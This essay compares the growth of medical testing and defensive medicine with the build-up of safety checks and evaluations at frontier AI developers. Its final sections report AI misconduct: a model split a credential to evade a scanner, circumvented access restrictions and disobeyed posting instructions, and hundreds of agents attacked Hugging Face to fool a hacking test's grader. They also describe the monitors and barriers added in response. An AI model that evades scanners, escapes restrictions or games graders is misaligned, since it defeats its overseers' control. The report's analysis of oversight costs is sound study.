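Angioplasty began to replace bypass surgery later, after it improved. Doctors began to insert stents, small coils that hold the artery open. The share of New York's angioplasty patients who received one rose from 1% in 1993 to 71% in 1997. With better results, doctors could offer angioplasty to sicker people. Among patients with moderate disease, 62% had angioplasty rather than a bypass in 1993, but angioplasty made up 79% of the procedures hospitals added for this group over the next two years. After 1997 the rate of bypass surgery fell while angioplasty kept growing.

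Cutler and Huckman estimated how 100 extra angioplasties at the end of the 1990s affected spending. About 75 went to patients who would otherwise have had neither angioplasty nor bypass surgery. Each of these added roughly $7,900 to spending over five years, or $594,000 in total. The other 25 or so replaced a bypass and saved about $2,700 each, or $66,000 in total. Spending therefore rose by $528,000, and the savings from substitution offset only 11% of the cost of expansion. In a second version of their model, the savings offset 16%.

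On the same figures, about 75 of every 100 extra angioplasties would have had to replace a bypass before total spending fell, because each replacement saved little. An angioplasty initially cost about $11,000 less than a bypass, but arteries often closed again, and further treatment used up most of the difference within five years. These costs come from patients treated between 1988 and 1991, before stents, so the saving may have changed since. The added cost is also uncertain. The paper's text gives about $20,800 per patient, not $7,900, and with that figure substitution would have cancelled only about 4% of the added cost.

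### Cheaper procedures, and more of them

Keyhole surgery had a similar effect on the treatment of gallbladder disease. The surgeon works through small cuts, which makes the operation cheaper and easier on the patient than open surgery. But total spending on gallbladder disease at first went up, according to a 1993 study by Legorreta and colleagues that Cutler and Huckman cite. People with mild disease who would have put up with their symptoms rather than have open surgery now chose the keyhole operation.

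If the price of an operation falls by a quarter, total spending returns to its old level once surgeons perform a third more operations. For an insured patient, the price may matter less than the pain, the risk and the weeks off work, all of which keyhole surgery reduced. Delay and staff time probably deter AI developers from running some checks in the same way, so developers may run a check more often once it becomes quick and automatic, even if it uses as much computing as before.

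Scanners are more like AI checks than operations are, because their purpose is to find problems. CT scanners came into use in the 1970s, and MRI followed in the 1980s. Before then, doctors often needed exploratory surgery to make a reliable diagnosis. A scan can cost far less than surgery, but it is so much easier to order that total spending on diagnosis rose. The CBO's Baker compares this to computers, on which people spent more as processing power became cheaper.

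A scan also affects spending on other care. It can make another test unnecessary, but Neumann and Weinstein point out that it can also raise a new suspicion that doctors need further tests to confirm. Eisenberg and colleagues studied several pairs of old and new diagnostic tests in 1989 and found that the new tests tended to complement the old ones rather than replace them. A few pairs of tests from the 1980s are limited evidence, but they are more relevant to AI evaluations than evidence about surgery is.

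In the early 2000s, the number of images doctors ordered for every 1,000 members of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, rose by about 80 each year. Growth slowed sharply between 2006 and 2008. *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?* (Cutler and Klarnet, 2026) lists several likely reasons. Doctors worried more about radiation and about finding harmless abnormalities that led to needless procedures, while insurers cut their payments and began to require approval in advance. Electronic records also let a new doctor look at an old image instead of ordering another. Cutler and Klarnet found no such slowdown in other countries, so the cause was probably American payment or practice rather than a limit on how many scans are useful.

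### Technologies that saved money

Cimetidine, a drug for stomach ulcers, is an early example of a technology that lowered costs. Neumann and Weinstein cite analyses in which it gave good value and cost less overall than the standard treatment.

Hip and knee replacement became cheaper through a series of small improvements. Surgeons used to make a cut 10 to 12 inches long. In the early 2000s the average patient stayed in hospital for five days, and 30% then moved to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. Smaller cuts, better implants and better anaesthesia allowed many more patients to go straight home. By 2024 more than three-quarters of Medicare's hip and knee replacements took place without a hospital admission. Cutler and Klarnet estimate that major surgery costs about 40% less without an admission. Surgeons would have to perform two-thirds more operations for total spending to return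 to its earlier level.

In 2008 Baker could find few new treatments with clearly demonstrated long-term savings. He also noted that a treatment that saves lives can raise total spending, since the survivors need care for years. Cutler and Klarnet, writing 18 years later, think that savings have become more common. In their explanation, the first effective treatment for a condition nearly always adds to spending, because doctors could do little before it and so spent little. It usually leaves some patients uncured or with side effects, which gives companies a reason to develop something better. The next treatment then competes with an existing one and can replace some of the spending on it. From the 1960s to the 1990s many conditions, including heart disease and many cancers, were getting their first effective treatments at about the same time.

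The history of angioplasty fits this account reasonably well, since expansion came first and substitution later. If AI assurance follows a similar course, costs should rise fastest while developers are first learning to test for a danger, and more slowly once they are replacing one test for it with another. However, new dangers could keep restarting this process in AI, whereas medicine has had a fairly stable list of diseases.

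### How insurance and innovation feed each other

According to Baker, American patients paid 52% of the cost of their care out of pocket in 1965 and 15% in 2005. A patient who pays 15% of a $10,000 treatment has reason to accept it if it is worth $1,500 to them.

The economist Burton Weisbrod argued in *The Health Care Quadrilemma* (1991) that insurance affects which treatments companies develop. If insurers pay whatever a treatment costs, companies can profit from developing anything that works slightly better, however expensive it is. Costly new treatments make serious illness more expensive to treat, so people want more insurance against it, which enlarges the market for the next costly treatment. Weisbrod thought the form of payment mattered as much as the amount. A hospital that receives a fixed sum per patient keeps whatever it saves, so companies have a reason to develop cheaper methods.

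In the 1980s, Medicare began paying hospitals a fixed amount per admission. The payment covered only a fraction of the price of cochlear implants, devices that restore some hearing to deaf people. Regulators had approved the implants and several medical associations supported them, but hospitals almost stopped adopting them, according to research by Kane and Manoukian that Neumann and Weinstein cite. Changing who bears the cost can therefore hold back useful technologies as well as wasteful ones.

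Economists have not managed to measure the whole feedback loop between insurance and medical technology. Baker reports that more generous insurance accounts for 10–13% of long-term spending growth, assuming technology would have been the same without it. But insurance probably also hastened the arrival of costly technology, and the residual method attributes the resulting spending to technology.

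### What the money bought

Higher health spending may be worthwhile. Before dialysis, people with severe kidney failure soon died. Cutler and Huckman judge that angioplasty improved health enough to justify its cost in patients who would otherwise have received only medicines. In patients who would otherwise have had a bypass, it cost less and worked at least as well. Economists such as Robert Hall and Charles Jones also argue that people sensibly spend a larger share of their income on health as they grow richer, because they value an extra year of life more than additional goods.

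This is a good answer to anyone who treats the growth of medical spending as pure waste, but it is a weaker defence of the latest additions, just as one can infer little about the sixth stool test from the average cost of all six. If each added year of life costs three times as much as it used to, recent spending buys less than early spending did, even if the total is still worth having. A growing assurance share could also be justified if more capable models are more dangerous. To find out, developers would need to know what their newest checks catch, which they can't learn from the total cost.

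### The slowdown since the mid-2000s

American health spending has risen much more slowly as a share of GDP since 2010 than the earlier trend suggested. The country spent 17.2% of GDP on health care that year, on a slightly wider definition than Baker's. The government's forecast, extended to 2024, implied 21.2%. Cutler and Klarnet report that actual spending in 2024 was 18.0%, nearly $1 trillion less than expected. The CBO's long-range projection from 2008 now looks even further off. It had health care reaching 31% of GDP by 2035 and 49% by 2082, though the CBO presented these figures to illustrate where existing law would lead, not to predict what would happen.

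Cutler and Klarnet attribute about 21% of the gap between forecast and actual spending to technology that saves money, such as drugs that prevent heart attacks and surgery without a hospital stay. Slower growth in medical prices explains about 24%. Lower demand explains 10–26%, partly because insurers restricted care and made patients pay more of the bill. Healthier people and falling prices for older technologies, including drugs whose patents had expired, together account for about 13%. Between a sixth and a third of the gap remains unexplained. Better technology helped, but pressure from those paying for care probably mattered at least as much.

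Smith and Newhouse give technology a larger role. They find that its contribution to annual spending growth fell around 2004, by an average of 1.1 percentage points across 20 countries. Since they measure technology as a residual, the drop could also reflect tighter insurance rules or anything else that changed in many countries at about that time.

The slowdown may not last. Health care's share of the economy was also flat for most of the 1990s, when American insurers bargained hard with hospitals and doctors. It then rose from 12.5% in 1999 to 14.5% in 2005, after patients and doctors had forced insurers to relax their restrictions. Growth picked up again in 2023 and 2024 and continued into 2025. Conversable Economist's *Bending the Curve of Health Care Costs at Last* (2026) gives two forecasts. Government economists expect the share to rise from 17.6% in 2023 to 20.3% a decade later, mainly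 because the population is ageing. Smith and Newhouse expect it to rise by about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2028 and 2038, with spending per person growing by 2.6–2.7% a year after inflation, compared with 4.3% between 1970 and 2009. Health care costs would still compound under either forecast, though Smith and Newhouse expect them to do so much more slowly than before.

### Who pays for the next check

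The largest difference between medicine and AI assurance is that insurers pay for most medical care, while AI developers pay for most of their own checks. A developer that adds a redundant evaluation pays for the computing and staff time and may lose a week of sales, whereas a doctor who orders a needless scan and the patient who has it lose nothing comparable. A company selling a new AI test also has to persuade a customer who will pay the full price, so Weisbrod's loop should be much weaker in AI assurance.

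The difference is one of degree, because staff who add a check may not be held responsible for the delay it causes another team, and some outside assessors, such as Transluce, pay part of the cost themselves. A developer may also run too few checks if it pays for all of them but bears only part of the harm from a missed failure. This problem is less common in medicine when patients are well insured.

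Cutler and Klarnet cite research in which people who moved to a plan that made them pay much more of their own medical bills cut their spending by about 15%, but that saving happens only once. The CBO's Baker similarly notes that American insurers that managed care closely spent less by keeping patients out of hospital, but their spending then grew at about the same rate as that of other insurers, because new technology kept arriving for their patients too. Because AI developers pay for their own checks, they should be quicker than hospitals to drop one that finds nothing. The insurers' experience suggests that watching costs closely would lower the assurance share without necessarily stopping its growth.

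## Why doctors add tests and seldom withdraw them

Insurance makes an unnecessary test cheap for both doctor and patient, but the doctor still needs a reason to order it. One common reason is defensive practice, which means doing checks mainly to protect a person or firm from blame or liability. American states have changed their malpractice laws many times since the 1970s, so economists can compare how doctors behave when it is easier or harder for patients to sue.

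### Why ordering the test is the safer choice

Suppose a doctor sends a patient with a headache home without a brain scan, and the patient turns out to have a tumour. The mistake is obvious, and the patient's lawyer can name the scan that would have found the tumour. If the doctor orders a scan and it shows nothing, the patient goes home reassured and nobody asks whether the scan was necessary.

In an invented example, a scan costs $500 and finds a treatable tumour in one of every 20,000 patients with ordinary headaches. Finding the tumour is worth $2 million to the patient, so the scan is worth $100 on average. The doctor doesn't pay for the scan, but a missed tumour would cost the doctor perhaps $200,000 in lost time, distress and damage to reputation, or $10 per patient on average. The doctor therefore gains $10 by ordering a scan that costs $400 more than it is worth to the patient. If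 the doctor had to pay even a tenth of the price, $50, ordering the scan would no longer be worthwhile for the doctor.

Malpractice insurance covers the damages but not the distress or the months of litigation. Patients have sued 31% of American doctors at some point in their careers, and more than 70% of those claims ended without a payment, according to *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review of research on malpractice law. Fear of lawsuits can reduce care as well as add to it. The review describes "negative" defensive medicine, in which doctors avoid risky patients or procedures.

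Extra care may protect doctors from malpractice claims. The clinical review *Defensive Medicine* cites a study in which doctors who spent about $39,400 per hospital stay had a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for those who spent about $19,700. The higher-spending doctors may have been more skilful or treated different patients, so the study does not prove that spending prevented claims. But a doctor who knew these figures would have little reason to order fewer tests.

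A lawsuit against a colleague can change what doctors order, at least for a while. Medical Economics' *Defensive medicine and malpractice* (2019) describes a study by Dan Ly of Harvard, who used the insurance claims of a fifth of Florida's Medicare patients. Doctors ordered more scans in the three months after a colleague's malpractice report, especially if the patient in the report had died. The effect dropped steeply in the following three months.

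### When common practice becomes the legal standard

A patient who sues must show that the doctor fell short of a professional standard. American courts traditionally based that standard on what doctors usually did. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes case law on the "customary and proper methods of diagnosis or treatment" in the doctor's branch of medicine.

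Under this rule, cautious doctors can raise the standard for everyone. Suppose one in ten doctors scans every patient with a headache. The other nine are following custom, so they are fairly safe from lawsuits. If the number who scan rises to seven in ten, the remaining three depart from custom, so they start scanning too, even though there is no new evidence for it. Going back is harder, because the first doctor to stop scanning departs from custom even if the evidence supports stopping. That evidence also becomes harder to collect once every patient is scanned, because researchers have no unscanned patients for comparison.

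Changes in the law have weakened this ratchet. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law influence courts, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that the restatement bases the standard on reasonable care, which custom informs but does not determine. Peters (2024), a law professor who supports the change, points out that many states had already abandoned the custom-based standard and that others ignored it in practice. A doctor who drops a useless test can now argue that dropping it was reasonable, but the doctor still has to persuade a jury, and other doctors' habits remain evidence. Economists have measured how doctors respond to the threat of lawsuits, but the size of the ratchet is much less certain.

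### Heart patients in states that limited lawsuits

In 1996, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan published the best-known estimate of defensive medicine. They used Medicare's records of nearly all older Americans who entered hospital with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Some states had recently limited malpractice claims directly, for example by capping the damages a patient could win. The study compared how hospital spending per patient changed in those states and in the others.

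Kessler (1999) reports in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* that direct limits on malpractice liability reduced hospital spending by 5–9%. Deaths and serious complications hardly changed, so the care doctors stopped providing had apparently achieved little. Kessler and McClellan estimate that this care cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient alive a year later. Spending fell more for patients with milder disease, for whom doctors have more choice about how much to do. They later found that malpractice pressure affected diagnosis more than treatment.

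This result has not held up well. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, a research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examines nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005. Hospital spending per Medicare patient did not change significantly, and spending on doctors' services rose by 4–5%. The brief also re-examines the caps of the 1980s and finds a fall in spending similar to Kessler and McClellan's when it uses statistical controls like theirs, but additional controls shrink the fall to nearly zero. Doctors may respond to a cap by taking on risky procedures they used to avoid, which would offset any savings on defensive tests.

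Emergency departments seemed a likely place to find defensive testing, since doctors there know little about their patients and have scanners close by. Between 2003 and 2005, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina changed their laws so that patients had to prove gross negligence to win a malpractice case against an emergency doctor. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared Medicare patients in emergency departments in those states with patients in neighbouring states from 1997 to 2011. Neither the use of CT and MRI scans nor hospital admissions fell in any of the three states. Charges per visit fell only in Georgia, by 3.6%.

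Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings on malpractice reform. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce total health care use without making patients worse off, but they found no clear change in diagnostic testing. Some studies found that doctors ordered fewer scans after a reform, and others found that they ordered more. A hospital association paid for the review, and hospitals benefit from limits on lawsuits. The association would presumably have preferred a clear fall in testing, which makes the mixed result more credible.

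### Patients who cannot sue

Capping damages makes lawsuits less costly for doctors but does not end them. The American military's health system offers a closer test of what happens when patients cannot sue at all. Active-duty personnel cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them at a hospital on a base. Their families can sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and all patients can sue over care at a civilian hospital.

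In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these rules to estimate how much care depends on the right to sue. They compared the care of active-duty patients on base, who could not sue, with that of active-duty patients off base, who could. They then subtracted the on-base/off-base difference among patients who could sue in either place, to account for other differences between military and civilian hospitals. They also followed areas where a base hospital closed, which sent active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. The records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013.

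Frakes and Gruber found that spending on hospital inpatients was about 5% lower when the patients could not sue, and they found no measurable harm to the patients' health. They call the evidence for the 5% figure "suggestive" in the published paper. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, gives a larger difference of 22% for diagnostic testing. Military doctors are more likely to be salaried than other American doctors, and their active-duty patients are younger and fitter than most, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

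The 22% difference in testing is hard to reconcile with the finding that scans did not fall in three states' emergency departments. Complete immunity may affect doctors more than a higher standard of proof does. Emergency doctors may also have kept ordering scans out of habit, or because a scan is the quickest way to settle a question in a crowded department. If so, doctors who start ordering a test for fear of being sued can keep ordering it after they no longer have that fear.

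Mello and colleagues (2010) produced the standard estimate of the national cost. Harvard School of Public Health's *Medical liability costs in U.S. pegged at 2.4 percent* (2010) gives the estimated cost of the whole malpractice system as $55.6 billion in 2008, or 2.4% of health spending. Defensive medicine accounted for $45.6 billion of this, about 2% of health spending, and payments to patients for $5.7 billion. In an email quoted in Paduda's *Defensive medicine* (2010), Mello explains that her team based the hospital part of the estimate on Kessler and McClellan's work. She rates the supporting evidence as low in quality because the estimate extends results for older heart patients to everyone. The national figure therefore does not independently confirm the 1996 study, and it is probably too high if the later re-analysis is right.

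Even if defensive medicine makes up 2% of American health spending, it explains little of the growth in that spending. Health care took up about 15% of GDP in 2005, so defensive medicine took up about 0.3%. If doctors had practised none in 1965, it would account for only 0.3 of the roughly ten percentage points by which health care's share of GDP rose between 1965 and 2005. If it instead stayed at 2% of health spending throughout, its share did not compound.

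### Why doctors report more defensive care than economists find

In a 2005 survey by Studdert and colleagues, 93% of Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties said they practised defensive medicine. That figure is compatible with a cost of 2%, because it counts doctors who ever do it, while economists estimate its share of all care. If every doctor ordered one defensive scan a month, the survey result would be 100% even though the cost would be tiny.

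Mello's team chose not to use surveys. She suggests that doctors may exaggerate, consciously or not, because they want the law changed. They may also be unable to separate their motives, since a test can seem both good for the patient and good protection against lawsuits. The clinical review *Defensive Medicine* gives an estimate of 2.9% of inpatient costs for purely defensive care and another 10.1% for partly defensive care. Including the partly defensive care makes the total more than four times as large, but nobody knows how much of that care doctors would drop if the threat of lawsuits disappeared.

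Doctors' fear of malpractice suits also does not closely follow their legal risk. A study by Carrier and colleagues, reported in Insurance Journal (2013), found that doctors more worried about malpractice tested more aggressively, but it found no consistent relationship between testing and objective measures of risk, such as whether a state capped damages. In Kessler and McClellan's survey work, however, doctors in states that adopted reforms said that malpractice pressure affected them less than before. If fear responds only weakly to the law, studies of legal reform will miss some defensive testing, and changing the law will do little to reduce it.

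### Choosing Wisely

Doctors could also offset new tests by giving up old ones that don't help. In 2012 the American Board of Internal Medicine's foundation began a campaign called Choosing Wisely, in which medical societies listed tests and treatments that patients usually don't need. The campaign aimed to persuade doctors and patients by informing them.

The early results were poor. Syrop, in *Choosing Wisely Campaign Only Modestly Reduces Unnecessary Services*, reports that Alan Rosenberg and colleagues followed seven listed services among members of health plans run by the insurer Anthem. Only two became less common, and the other five stayed the same or increased. The two reductions were small. Scans for simple headaches fell from 14.9% to 13.4%, and heart imaging for people without heart disease from 10.8% to 9.7%, according to The Hospitalist's *Have the Choosing Wisely campaign recommendations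 led to changes in practice?*

Mafi, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending*, used the records of 21 million older Americans in traditional Medicare to examine 32 services that rarely benefit patients. The share of people who received at least one of these services fell from 36.3% in 2014 to 33.6% in 2018. Some kinds of service declined much more than others.

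| Low-value service | Uses per 1,000 people, 2014 | Uses per 1,000 people, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before surgery | 223.6 | 175.0 | −22% |
| Preventive screening | 118.0 | 91.2 | −23% |
| Diagnostic tests | 12.6 | 13.5 | +7% |
| Prescription drugs | 321.3 | 350.4 | +9% |
| Invasive procedures | 2.5 | 2.7 | +8% |
| All 32 services | 677.8 | 632.7 | −7% |

Laboratory tests before low-risk surgery fell by 47.6 uses per 1,000 people, more than the net fall of 45.1 for all 32 services together. Doctors can drop a routine test on a large scale, but the campaign may not have caused the fall, because Mafi and colleagues had no comparison group outside the campaign and insurers were also changing how they paid doctors in those years. The diagnostic tests in the table, which include scans for headaches, back pain and fainting, became slightly more common. Doctors order these for patients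 who have a complaint and want an explanation, whereas laboratory tests before low-risk surgery are often just routine.

Levinson and Leis (2022), in *Improving healthcare value*, write that the medical societies' lists also emphasised "easy wins" and that most unnecessary care is mixed up with appropriate care. A scan that is useless for one patient with back pain may be essential for the next, so no list can simply rule it out. The foundation has since ended the American campaign, though others continue abroad, according to *Perspectives on low-value care and barriers to de-implementation among primary care physicians*.

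Lawsuits are only one reason such care persists. In interviews for *Key Factors that Promote Low-Value Care*, experts from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands also blamed payment systems, the drug and device industries, medical education and a culture in which more care seems better. Dutch patients sue much less often than Americans do, yet 67% of primary care doctors in a Dutch survey thought their health system regularly provided care of little value.

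### What has worked better than advice

Programmes that change how doctors work have done better than lists. *Measuring and minimizing low-value care*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a systematic review of 131 articles on attempts to put Choosing Wisely into practice in the United States. The most effective programmes targeted doctors rather than patients, combined several measures and required action instead of only supplying information. For example, a hospital might remove a blood test from its standard order form, require doctors who still want it to give a reason and show them how often their colleagues order it.

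Removing a test from the form means doctors no longer order it by default. To skip a test that is already on the form, a busy doctor has to notice it, judge it unnecessary and accept some responsibility for leaving it out. Once the test is off the form, ordering it takes extra effort. Insurers' demands for advance approval work similarly, and probably helped to slow Medicare's imaging boom.

Financial pressure and legal reform have partly overlapping effects on defensive care. Kessler reports that limits on liability reduced defensive care less in areas where many patients belonged to insurance plans that managed care closely, probably because those plans had already removed some of the care that doctors would otherwise have dropped in response to the limits.

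### One finding leads to the next test

A scan of the abdomen for suspected kidney stones may show a small lump on another organ. Most of these lumps are harmless, but the radiologist has to report them, and a doctor who ignores a written report takes a greater legal risk than one who never ordered the scan. So the doctor orders a more detailed scan and, if that is unclear, a biopsy. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but the patient may have been better off without the first scan.

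The follow-ups can cost far more than the original test. Cataract surgery, for example, is so safe that an electrocardiogram beforehand brings little or no benefit. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) measures the chain of follow-ups, or "care cascade", after these tests among Medicare patients. About 16% of patients who had the test went on to have at least one further test, treatment or visit that it might have caused. Based on a comparison with similar patients who had no electrocardiogram, the additional care cost Medicare up to about $35 million a year, while the electrocardiograms themselves cost $3.3 million.

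Dropping this test would save a hospital much more than the test's price, and dropping an evaluation that often gives ambiguous results might do the same for a developer.

### Safety clutter

Checks accumulate outside medicine too, including in companies that pay for their own checks. In *Safety clutter*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018) use the term for procedures, documents, roles and activities that are carried out in the name of safety but do not make the actual work safer. They describe three ways it arises: duplication, as when a worker fills in two forms about the same hazard; generalisation, as when a company applies a rule for building sites to its offices; and over-specification, in which a procedure prescribes more detail than the job needs.

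Rae and colleagues argue that companies have many occasions to add a safety rule and few to remove one. After an accident, investigators recommend something new, and a manager who adopts it shows that the company has responded. Nobody investigates a year without accidents to find out which rules did nothing. A manager who removes a rule gets little thanks for the time saved but will be blamed if an accident follows, whether or not the rule would have prevented it. Rae and colleagues do not measure how much of industry's safety work is clutter.

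Kessler argues that without insurance to hide the cost of care, defensive medicine would be unlikely to be an important social problem. Safety clutter is a difficulty for this view because it occurs in industrial firms, where no insurer pays for the paperwork. But the safety manager who writes a new rule doesn't lose ten minutes a day to following it, so the firm has a similar separation between the person who decides and the people who bear the burden.

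How long a list of checks gets depends on how many a developer retires as well as how many it adds. Suppose a developer adds 10 checks every year. If it also retires a tenth of its checks each year, the total levels off at about 100, when it retires as many as it adds. If it retires only 2%, the total levels off at about 500. If it starts with 100 and never retires any, it has 200 after ten years, but annual growth falls from 10% in the first year to about 5% in the tenth. Keeping every old check makes assurance much more expensive, but the number of checks keeps growing by the same percentage only if developers also add more each year than the year before.

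### Blame and liability in AI

AI developers have the same reason as hospitals to add a check after something goes wrong. A company that changes nothing after an incident will find it hard to explain a second one to customers, journalists or a court. But such a check is not necessarily defensive, in the sense of being run mainly so that the company can later say it ran it. OpenAI's session monitor, for example, covered a kind of failure that its scanner could not detect.

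Such checks may last longer in AI than in medicine. The Florida doctors soon went back to ordering fewer scans, because they had to decide again for every patient. Once engineers add an evaluation to an automated test suite, it runs on every new model until someone removes it. That person takes the same personal risk as the manager who removes a safety rule.

Custom could also push AI developers to copy one another. If every other frontier developer tests its models for help with biological weapons, one that doesn't will look careless. But outside medicine, Peters notes, following custom helps to show whether someone was negligent but doesn't settle the question. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios for weather forecasts. Few tugboats then carried such radios, but the court held the owner liable anyway. If courts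 treat AI developers the same way, a developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals tested just as little.

Courts have had decades to work out when a doctor is negligent, but they have decided few cases about harm from frontier AI. A developer that doesn't know how much care a court will expect may run extra checks to be sure it has done enough. It may also run too few, if it doubts that anyone could prove which model caused the harm. Liability could discourage testing, because a developer that records a dangerous result and releases the model anyway looks worse than one that never ran the test. A developer may also make its model refuse more requests, much as some doctors avoid risky patients. That would add little to the cost of assurance but make the model less useful.

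A developer's choice of checks also depends on who would bear the harm, so a developer can run too few checks for dangerous failures and too many for embarrassing ones. Suppose a $2 million evaluation lowers the chance of a serious accident by 1 in 1,000, and the accident would cost the developer $500 million and outsiders $10 billion. The evaluation would save everyone together $10.5 million on average, but it would save the developer only $500,000, so the developer would not run it on cost alone. Suppose another $2 million evaluation lowers by 1 in 100 the chance of an embarrassing failure that would send $500 million of business to a competitor. The developer would run this evaluation because it saves the company $5 million on average, even though most of the loss it prevents would have been the competitor's gain.

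In Kessler's analysis of medicine, health insurance encourages too many tests, while malpractice insurance encourages too little care because doctors don't pay the full cost of injuries. AI developers pay for their own tests, which removes much of the first problem but not the second. A study of New York hospitals that Kessler cites found that only 1 in 15 people injured through negligence received compensation, even though patients know who treated them. People harmed by a cyberattack or disease outbreak that an AI model made possible would have a harder time getting compensation, since they may never learn that a model was involved, and the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

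## How checks have built up at frontier AI developers

Since 2023, frontier AI developers have announced many new checks and few removals. They usually explain what prompted a new check but seldom mention whether it replaced anything, and they have published the cost of only a few of the checks.

### Policies that call for more checks as models improve

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve had published a policy by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

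Most of these policies use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds protection. The developer runs evaluations to find out whether a model is approaching a threshold. If it is, the developer has to guard the model more closely against theft and limit what the public can do with it. Eight of the twelve policies also set conditions for halting a model's development.

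Under such a policy, the cost of safety rises with a model's abilities even if nobody changes the policy. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Anthropic's policy worked similarly in 2025. The company could not rule out that a new model had reached its threshold for biological weapons, so it added classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous exchanges.

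The policies also differ in how many dangers they cover. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's adds manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Each danger needs its own evaluations, because a hacking test doesn't measure what a model knows about viruses, so developers had good reason to make the early checks additive. They introduced those checks mostly in anticipation of harm, whereas OpenAI's largest additions in 2026 followed incidents.

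### The model that OpenAI took out of use

By March 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for its staff. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor reviewed sessions after they ended and passed suspicious ones to people. A review at that stage cannot stop a problem in progress, which matters more when a model works alone for hours or days.

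The long-running model that split a credential to get it past a scanner also disobeyed an instruction about where to post its results. In one internal test, OpenAI told it to post them only in the company's chat system. The model spent about an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access, then followed the test's public instructions instead and published the results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. The old evaluations were as good as before, but the new model was persistent enough to fail in a way they did not cover.

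OpenAI disclosed all this on 20 July 2026, several weeks after it had restored limited access, so the pause itself came earlier. It took four measures before letting staff use the model again:

- It wrote new evaluations based on the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions.
- It added the monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it.
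- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

Only the evaluations and the monitor are clearly safety assurance. The extra training is a different part of the alignment tax. With the inspection tools, users do some of the checking themselves, and no safety budget includes their time.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The test favoured the safeguards, because OpenAI had built them in response to incidents like these. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access, which is better evidence, though access was still limited.

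OpenAI published no figure for the cost. An employee who writes under the name roon, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, said the company had withdrawn a well-loved system for testing "at expense to internal acceleration". The newsletter's author objects that a company that keeps patching the latest problem this way is "sitting on a time bomb". If he is right, each incident adds another evaluation without making the next kind of failure less likely. OpenAI wrote that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so it combines testing with closely monitored use and turns what it learns into further evaluations. Under this approach, the number of evaluations will keep growing unless OpenAI retires old ones.

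### The Hugging Face breach and Astra

About 700 AI agents took part in the July attacks on Hugging Face as part of an effort to fool the program that scored a hacking test, according to Semafor. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days its authors spent at OpenAI to work out what the agents had done and why. The analysis required $400,000 of model use, which no regular testing budget would have included.

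Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume. That review was still under way on 7 August, when OpenAI decided it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its testing and slow Astra's development, as the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI later concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* acknowledges delays to parts of the model's development and release.

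The two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the longer hold on OpenAI's largest run came after both an unexpected accident and a model becoming capable enough to trigger a rule OpenAI had written years earlier. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much each event contributed to the delays.

OpenAI also strengthened the barriers around its models. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluation, which the company's strongest models attacked on a large scale to find weaknesses. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI therefore added a barrier, red-teaming of the barrier, and a monitor in case the barrier fails. A reliable enough barrier could make some monitoring unnecessary, but OpenAI had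 little reason to rely on one after that summer.

OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring. It had focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, and left out some other work in which models used tools. In August it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its existing model Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring for all use with tools.

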